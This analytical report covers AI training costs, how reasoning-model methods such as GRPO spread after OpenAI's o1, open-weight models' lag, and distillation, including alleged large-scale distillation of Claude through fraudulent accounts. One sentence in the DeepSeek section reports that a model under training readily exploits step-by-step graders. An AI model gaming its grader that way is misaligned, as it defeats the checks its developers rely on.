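Grok 4 was an unusually wasteful model, however. If Suleyman's comparison is right, OpenAI pre-trained the base model of GPT-5.6 with about 10^26 operations. That would cost about $240 million before reinforcement learning, at the rental price and chip utilisation assumed for MAI-Base-2, or about fifty times the figure for GPT-3.

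Start-up funding has grown almost as fast as the cost of training runs. Anthropic's first round, $124 million in 2021, would have paid for 27 runs the size of GPT-3. SSI's $8 billion would pay for 16 runs the size of Grok 4, and Thinking Machines' first $2 billion would pay for four. The cost of the final training run alone therefore does not shut these companies out. A bigger change since 2021 is that their rivals now spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute, much of it on experiments. In its first years, Anthropic had to catch up with a small company that had just trained GPT-3.

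### Whether a new method can beat more chips

The case for investing in these start-ups depends on researchers like Sutskever. In 2012 he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming chips and beat every established group in the field's main competition by a wide margin. He argues that AI has returned to an "age of research". He thinks adding data, parameters and chips will still bring progress, but not leaps like those of the past decade, because today's models generalise much worse than people do. If he is right, a small group that solves the problem of poor generalisation could overtake companies with far more hardware.

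Critics reply that those companies would copy the method before its inventor could scale it. Suppose that a start-up has compute c, its richest rival has compute C, and the new method makes each unit of compute k times as effective. The start-up leads only while

k × c > C

and once the rival adopts the method, the rival's effective compute becomes k × C and its old advantage returns. With the rough figures above, Reflection would need a method about 38 times as efficient as OpenAI's just to match OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. Gains of that size do occur, as Magic's fiftyfold saving over a DeepSeek model showed, but a start-up would have to achieve one over the best private methods.

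The history of AlexNet also supports the critics. Its three inventors published the method, other groups adopted it within a year, and Google bought the inventors' company in 2013. SSI publishes nothing, which should delay imitation. But its staff can still leave, and both SSI and Thinking Machines have already lost co-founders to larger rivals. SSI also needs up to a year to install its new chips, while a competitor that learned of SSI's method could start testing it at once.

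Investors can make a reasonable bet on a start-up that will probably never catch up. Ignoring later share issues and the wait for a return, someone who bought into SSI at a valuation of $32 billion breaks even on average if it has a 3.2 per cent chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worthless. FutureSearch gives SSI a 10 per cent chance of having a frontier model by November 2027. Investors may also get their money back if a larger company buys the start-up or hires its staff, as happened with Inflection and Adept. FutureSearch therefore goes too far when it concludes that people who fund these labs must expect language models to level off. It argues that otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any newcomer has a serious model.

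## How reasoning models spread after OpenAI's o1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, but disclosed only an outline of how it had trained them. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught the model to write out a long "chain of thought", correct its mistakes and change approach when one wasn't working. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 9.3 per cent of the problems, o1-preview 44.6 per cent and the unfinished full version of o1 74.4 per cent. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly for "competitive advantage".

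The secrecy didn't protect OpenAI's lead for long. Two Chinese companies had their own reasoning models within eleven weeks, and Google passed o1 the following March. Because o1 has a definite release date and so many developers followed it, it is probably the best case for measuring how quickly an idea spreads between developers.

### Who followed, and when

The scores below come from the ECI run that Epoch AI published in May 2026. Some of these models scored up to three points lower in an October 2025 run.

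| Developer | Reasoning model | Date | Months after o1-preview | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 136.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 2.3 | – |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 2.5 | – |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 5, 2024 | 2.8 | 142.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 3.2 | 136.4 (January version) |
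| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | 4.3 | 139.9 |
| xAI | Grok-3 mini | February 19, 2025 | 5.2 | 141.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 5.4 | 142.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | 6.4 | 145.1 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 | December 2025 | 15 | – |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 19 | 155.1 |
| Microsoft (AI division) | MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2, 2026 | 21 | – |

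Alibaba's QwQ had only 32 billion parameters, but in DeepSeek's tests it solved 50 per cent of the AIME problems, more than o1-preview. By the time Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed the full o1, OpenAI had already announced results for o3, so OpenAI's lead was longer than it appears from the release dates.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft took 15 to 21 months after o1 to release their own reasoning models, even though DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025 and they had far more chips than DeepSeek. Meta was relying on Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, while Amazon could sell Anthropic's reasoning models and Microsoft could sell OpenAI's. The delay probably had more to do with priorities than with access to the idea.

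### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek released R1's weights along with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues. A much longer version followed in September 2025, with details of the data and costs.

The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. They first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked examples. It attempted problems with checkable answers, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one or ran the model's code against tests. The program rewarded correct answers and the right format but did not score the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

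R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. The resulting model generated about 600,000 correct solutions. The team trained the base model on these and on 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

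Guo and colleagues also described what had failed. They tried using a model to grade each step of the reasoning, but the model being trained can easily exploit such graders. A search method from DeepMind's Go programs struggled because text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game. Reinforcement learning on base models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Such negative results can be as useful to a newcomer as the method that worked.

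### Group relative policy optimisation

The reinforcement learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, was older than o1. Shao and colleagues had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before o1-preview. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For R1, the group had 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
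3. The training software subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage".
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the model writes four answers and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, so subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. The standard deviation, using the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on a later variant of the method, is

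√((0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4) = 0.5

Dividing by 0.5 gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The software then makes the first and fourth answers more likely, token by token, and the other two less likely.

If only the first answer had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

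The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When one answer in 16 is right, the total size of the advantages is about half that of an evenly split group. Without the division, it would be about a quarter.

In the last step, the software maximises the average, over the group, of

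min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × drift

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to a range around 1. With ε at 0.2, making a good answer more than 1.2 times as likely in one update brings no further gain. DeepSeek used a much looser limit for R1. The drift term penalises the updated model for moving too far from a reference copy.

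The previous standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually of similar size, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves memory and computing power. In a DeepSeek test on a small model, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO therefore mainly reduces computing needs and tuning, and a developer could probably have built a reasoning model without it. Before o1, researchers lacked proof that reinforcement learning would work so well on a large scale.

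### What R1 cost compared with o1

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that later training added little compute, so it is mainly a guess about GPT-4o. Nearly all of R1's figure is also pre-training. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and six operations per token for each of its 37 billion active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24. The tenfold difference therefore mostly compares two base models and is weak evidence of whose reasoning training was more efficient.

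The training stages after the base model took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and DeepSeek put the cost at $294,000. Assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^23 operations, or 6 per cent of the base model's compute. The dollar figure leaves out salaries, experiments on smaller models and the base model itself, whose final training run DeepSeek had priced at $5.6 million. Even so, the figure suggests that a company with a good base model could add reasoning cheaply once it knew how. By then it didn't need its own base model, because DeepSeek had published V3's weights in December 2024.

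R1 matched o1 in mathematics, solving 79.8 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems against o1's 79.2. It did worse on the 2025 competition, held after its release, with 75 per cent against 80. The widest gap was on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where R1 scored 30 per cent and o1 scored 47. One would expect this gap if o1 had the larger base model, since reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't teach a model many new facts.

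### How the know-how travelled

The knowledge that the method worked spread fastest. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has shown that something is possible, the others put serious effort into it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released their previews before anyone had published a full recipe for a model like o1, so they must have relied mainly on OpenAI's hints and their own research. Epoch's writer also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the announcement. If this hearsay is true, Anthropic spent most of the five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet turning a known method into a product.

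These dates probably make copying look faster than it was. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that every major lab was publishing research on longer thinking time by mid-2024. Some followers may have been months into similar projects when o1 appeared.

A case from biology shows more clearly what an outsider can do with only an outline of a method. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier systems. Within seven months, a small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general design of AlphaFold 2, but DeepMind did not publish the exact architecture and training methods until July 15, 2021, the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. RoseTTAFold's average score on the field's main competition was 80.3, compared with 90.2 for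 AlphaFold 2, according to Epoch AI's reading of a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute, though that figure would be four times as high if the team used the fastest arithmetic units on its chips. The outline was enough for the team to get most of the way to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the unpublished details evidently still mattered.

Papers and open weights give other companies the details of how to build reasoning models. DeepSeek showed that its training method transfers by applying it to a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. The resulting model solved 47 per cent of the AIME problems, close to the 50 per cent solved by Alibaba's own QwQ. Companies could also modify R1 directly, as Microsoft did with MAI-DS-R1, or train smaller models on its outputs. Baidu, previously committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it decided to open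 ERNIE 4.5. Few rich companies publish as much as DeepSeek, although Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 is an exception.

New hires bring unpublished knowledge, such as which settings fail at full scale. Meta's first reasoning model, for instance, came only after its 2025 hiring spree. Hiring tends to favour the labs that pay most. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A poorer lab may therefore lose as much knowledge when staff leave as it gains by hiring.

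DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of their abilities. As a check, it applied its method to an Alibaba model from August 2024, before o1 was released. The resulting model solved 22 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 8 per cent for the version Alibaba had finished training in the usual way. The method therefore works without any text from o1, though OpenAI's older outputs may still have helped R1.

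### How far open-weight models trail

Any late entrant can download an open-weight model, so its own models have to trail the frontier by less than open-weight models do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, or about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or eight points.

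The second estimate depends heavily on a statistical choice. For each day, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the leading model in at least 5 per cent of these samples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by the frontier's pace of 14 points a year gives almost seven months.

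Epoch AI thinks even this may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the closed labs don't release everything they have. Narrower tests also give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven on a test of furniture assembly from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI found that Chinese models, both open and closed, have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

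A model can match an older one without being close to the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

### Whether each generation takes half as long

Cloutier and colleagues concluded that open models catch up twice as fast in each new generation. They divided the history of language models into an early era of scaling up, a reasoning era that began with o1-preview, and an agentic era that began with Claude Opus 4.5. For each era they picked benchmarks that mattered at the time. The early tests included school arithmetic and short programs, while the agentic ones cover software engineering, web research, work in a terminal and banking tasks. They scored each model as a percentage of the best result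 on each benchmark, then averaged those scores with equal weight. They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release.

They then measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era:

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17, counting from March 2023 |
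| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 |

Three intervals are very few for a trend, and each depends on the choice of models and tests. If the agentic era started with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on these tests, the last interval would be six months. On the ECI, Llama 3 70B had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo by April 2024, after about 14 months. R1 passed o1-preview in 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in 4.8, so the second interval was no longer than the third. But the first open model to score higher than the full o1 was Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, almost eight months after o1's release, which fits the halving much better. Open models have clearly caught up faster since 2023, but the evidence for a steady halving is weak.

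Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks, especially public ones that developers can tune for, are an imperfect guide to real work. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for their daily work. Longer safety testing might also make followers look faster by delaying the leaders' releases. Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the trend, because OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training, while Anthropic held the model behind Fable 5 for perhaps 114.

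### What copying doesn't save

A developer that copies an idea still has a lot of work to do. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Labs that could copy a complete recipe would have little need for so many experiments, although some must be attempts at new ideas.

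OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as Meta can, and they have more chips to test what they find. Published methods therefore help a follower catch up only if the leaders already had something as good. GRPO, for example, probably helped small labs more than OpenAI, which had a working method of its own. Epoch doubts that such gains could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

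The leaders have also become more secretive. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and DeepMind published its findings on model size and data in 2022, but OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4 in 2023. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. This secrecy may slow followers less than expected, since DeepSeek and Alibaba needed little more than the news that o1 worked to build their own reasoning models. A lab can't sell a model without revealing that it works. But it could use a new method privately for months before releasing a model, and its rivals would not know there was anything to copy.

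## Distillation: training on a stronger rival's outputs

When a lab sells access to a model, competitors can train their own models on its answers. This gives them some of the benefit of the experiments and computing power that the lab paid for. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. How much the student can learn depends partly on whether its developer can see the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words or only the text it produces.

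### Learning from probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced distillation as a way of transferring what a large model has learned to a small one that is cheaper to run. An image classifier gives each possible label a score, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(v_k / T) / Σ_j e^(v_j / T)

Here v_k is the teacher's score for label k, and T is a "temperature", normally 1. Suppose the teacher is given a photograph of a BMW and assigns scores of 10 to "car", 4 to "garbage truck" and 0 to "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.75, 0.25 and 0.005 per cent. At a temperature of 5, they are 70, 21 and 9 per cent. The higher temperature makes it clearer that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot, which is information the correct label doesn't contain.

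The student computes its own probabilities, q_k, in the same way, and training minimises

loss = −(1 − w) × T² × Σ_k p_k ln q_k − w × ln q_correct

The first term, computed at the high temperature, is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second, computed at a temperature of 1, is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Hinton and his colleagues got the best results with a small weight w on the second term. Raising the temperature weakens the first term's effect on the student's parameters by a factor of about T², so the factor T² in the formula keeps the two terms in balance.

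In a test on handwritten digits, a small "student" network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after learning from a larger "teacher" network, which made 67. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

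For a language model, the labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000, and the teacher produces a probability for each one at every position in a text. Only the teacher's owner can get all these probabilities, unless the model is open-weight, because getting them requires running the model oneself. Meta could train some Llama 4 models alongside the larger Behemoth because it owned both. Epoch AI doubts that an outsider could do the same through a paid service, since a student trained this way sees as much data as its teacher.

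### Learning from text

A paid service normally returns only text. The student's developer sends in questions, collects the answers and trains on them with the same loss as in pre-training:

loss = −Σ_i ln q(token i, given the question and the tokens before it)

Training on a huge number of answers to every question would give the same result as matching the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 1, because each token would appear about as often as its probability implies. With only one or two answers per question, the training data includes the tokens the teacher chose but not the alternatives, so the student needs more examples to learn as much. Strictly speaking, only matching the probabilities is distillation, but most people now use the word for training on answers too.

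A student trained on text can learn the teacher's style, procedures the teacher writes out step by step, and only the facts that appear in its answers. It can't learn reasoning that the service hides. Neither method gives the student's developer the teacher's training data, its code or the results of failed experiments. The student may also pick up the teacher's errors and biases.

Developers can also use a strong model to grade the student model's attempts or write practice tasks. The student then improves through reinforcement learning rather than by copying the strong model's answers.

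### The imitation models of 2023

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training on its outputs looked very successful. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model had about 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

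Tests of knowledge and skill gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20, and training on the conversations lowered its score to 15. ChatGPT scored 31. But the imitator had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81 per cent of the time, up from 13 per cent before training. Its answers were fluent and confident, and the crowd workers often missed the errors.

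Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions. Training on these raised the same base model's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training and that a developer gains more from a better base model than from more imitation data. They also expected imitation to work well between companies with equally good base models. This is encouraging for late entrants such as Meta and Microsoft, which can train strong base models of their own.

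Later developments have made the study's title look too pessimistic. Base models are now much better, so a student model starts with more knowledge. Reasoning models write out thousands of tokens of working, which show the student how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Developers also use far more data, and can check mathematical answers and code before training on them. The study had cautioned that it tried only simple ways of collecting data and did not use the teacher as a grader.

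### What R1's students kept

DeepSeek ran the best public test of the newer kind of distillation. It trained smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions, that it had used in R1's own training. These models learned from text alone and had no reinforcement learning of their own. (Epoch AI describes them as trained on R1's probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on written samples.) The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

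| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
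| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests but scored lower in science and programming. Its raw GPQA score overstates its ability, because guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter student kept 80 per cent of R1's advantage over guessing, while the smallest kept 19 per cent. GPQA requires much scientific knowledge, and a small model can store less of it. Scores on MATH held up better partly because it is an easier test. On the harder AIME problems, the smallest student solved little more than a third as many as R1.

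The largest student's 72.6 per cent on AIME was also far above the 47 per cent that the same Qwen base model reached through DeepSeek's reinforcement learning alone, and the student did better on the other three tests too. At that size, distillation from a strong reasoning model was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning.

### How much compute distillation saves

The 800,000 examples contain about four billion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes 7.7 × 10^20 operations. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about 530 hours. Three passes would take about 1 per cent of the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek used to train R1 from its base model. Buying four billion tokens from a paid service at, say, $10 per million would cost $40,000.

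These savings apply only to the stages after pre-training. Alibaba had pre-trained the Qwen models on about 18 trillion tokens. For the largest student, this took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek used for R1's base model, yet the student scored lower than R1 on every test. The smaller students took less compute to pre-train. The 7-billion-parameter student used about a quarter of R1's pre-training compute and scored fewer than five points below R1 on MATH, but 22 points below it on GPQA.

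Epoch AI compared the distilled models with models that reach the same scores without distillation. It found that the models without distillation needed several times as much pre-training compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on MATH, so a single benchmark can be misleading. To estimate how much compute distillation saves across a broad range of abilities, Epoch used two other cases, though it considers both weak evidence.

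One was Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI trained using distillation in some stages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the reasoning version came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 models of similar size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers claim only to have narrowed the gap with the best open models of its size, although Epoch AI says Olmo 3 beat them. Distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six in this project, because better data and methods must have contributed too, and Olmo 3 would have needed more training to match Qwen 3.

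The other case was OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, much like the smaller models distilled from R1.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad, nearly frontier ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. OpenAI's computing power has been roughly quadrupling each year, so a threefold reduction equals nine or ten months of its growth. That is a useful but one-time gain for a late entrant, and OpenAI's computing power will keep growing.

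### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers and accounts that hid who was using them. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter quoted by Euronext. The last column of the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the researcher Nathan Lambert.

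| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, politically acceptable replies | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of software tools | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | – | 290 billion |

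DeepSeek's share is surprisingly small. It is less than half the text used to train the models distilled from R1, and DeepSeek used some of the exchanges only to grade answers. DeepSeek may have taken more from other companies' models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing, but the traffic Anthropic found can't explain much of DeepSeek's progress. The other three totals are large enough to matter. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

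Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its announcement didn't include records that would let outsiders check the counts. Anthropic did say that it found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

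Just Security reports that as early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people believed to be connected with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Epoch AI mentions an analysis comparing the words and phrases that each model overuses. It suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on the outputs of OpenAI's models to training on Gemini's, but Epoch is unsure how much weight the analysis deserves.

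The US government took up the companies' complaint, first in a White House memo in April and then in an advisory from three security agencies on September 8. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes its central claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models they allegedly distilled. For example, Moonshot allegedly drew on Claude and GPT models from mid-2025, and Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not say it directed them.

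The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the data it obtained by distillation. Buying such data would add little, since even 100 billion tokens would cost only about $1 million at the assumed price. The figure also leaves out the much larger cost of developing the teacher models, which their owners paid.

### The replies and the dispute over terms

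The accused companies have said very little. TechInformed reported that none of the first three had yet responded publicly to Anthropic, and none of the six answered The Next Web's requests for comment in September. DeepSeek had earlier acknowledged that V3's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but did not say it had collected them on purpose. Chinese diplomats have been more outspoken. The embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and in September its spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

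Chinese officials were milder in private. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials raised the subject. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific promises.

Both sides accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. Anthropic acknowledges that labs routinely distil their own models, and the US agencies call it a useful research method. The dispute is about permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission. Breaking these terms is a contract issue, and American officials argue that some of the activity could also be theft of intellectual property. Osmonbekov (2026) adds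 that existing US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation.

Prominent US developers have also built new products on Chinese open-weight models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the Chinese developers published those weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic tries to stop Chinese companies from using its models.

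Breaking the terms would be riskier for late entrants in the United States than for a company in Beijing. OpenAI or Anthropic could sue them in an American court, and Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all have large contracts with one or both labs. Distilling from open-weight models is safer, and Meta reportedly used three of them for Muse Spark, but the best open-weight models trail the frontier by several months.

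### How much it explains

The US official who described the Chengdu meeting told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous and had reasons to favour the view they gave.

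Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. In another, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that the practice is common and that researchers often publish it openly. They are weaker evidence about the flagship models, because the projects were small and many aimed at narrow skills.

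A rough calculation supports the second view. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax and Z.AI together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold compute saving from distillation would account for about half of a tenfold gap, and the sixfold upper bound from Olmo 3 would account for about four-fifths. Distillation could therefore be the largest factor for some companies, but only if its benefit is near the top of the plausible range. Chinese developers also need less compute because they match the frontier's scores months later, when better methods have reduced the compute needed to reach them.

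Moonshot's Kimi K3, released as an open-weight model in July 2026, shows how much a Chinese lab still has to do for itself. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needed an enormous pre-training run. Moonshot allegedly collected 34 billion tokens from Claude, which is only about 0.1% of the 30 trillion that Microsoft used for the much smaller MAI-Base-1. Claude's answers could have improved K3's coding and agent skills a good deal, but they couldn't have given it most of its knowledge.

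K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated that it trailed the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months on that index. On the ECI, however, a preliminary score of 155.5 put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Coding and agent tasks make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index, and those are the skills that Moonshot allegedly sought from Claude. In advanced mathematics, K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

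In early November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the new version of the Artificial Analysis index, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap to 19. In Amazon's comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 on a public coding test but was far behind it on a private set of very long tasks. DeepSeek, whose R1 had started the alarm about Chinese models, had fallen behind Moonshot, with its V4-Pro scoring clearly lower than K3.

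The timing of Chinese progress also suggests that distillation may have helped. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, shortly after Moonshot's alleged campaign began. But followers may find it easier to improve because the leaders have shown them what works. Chinese labs may also have trained hard for the index's tests. And the analysis followed the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, which would exaggerate any trend.

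### What limits a student

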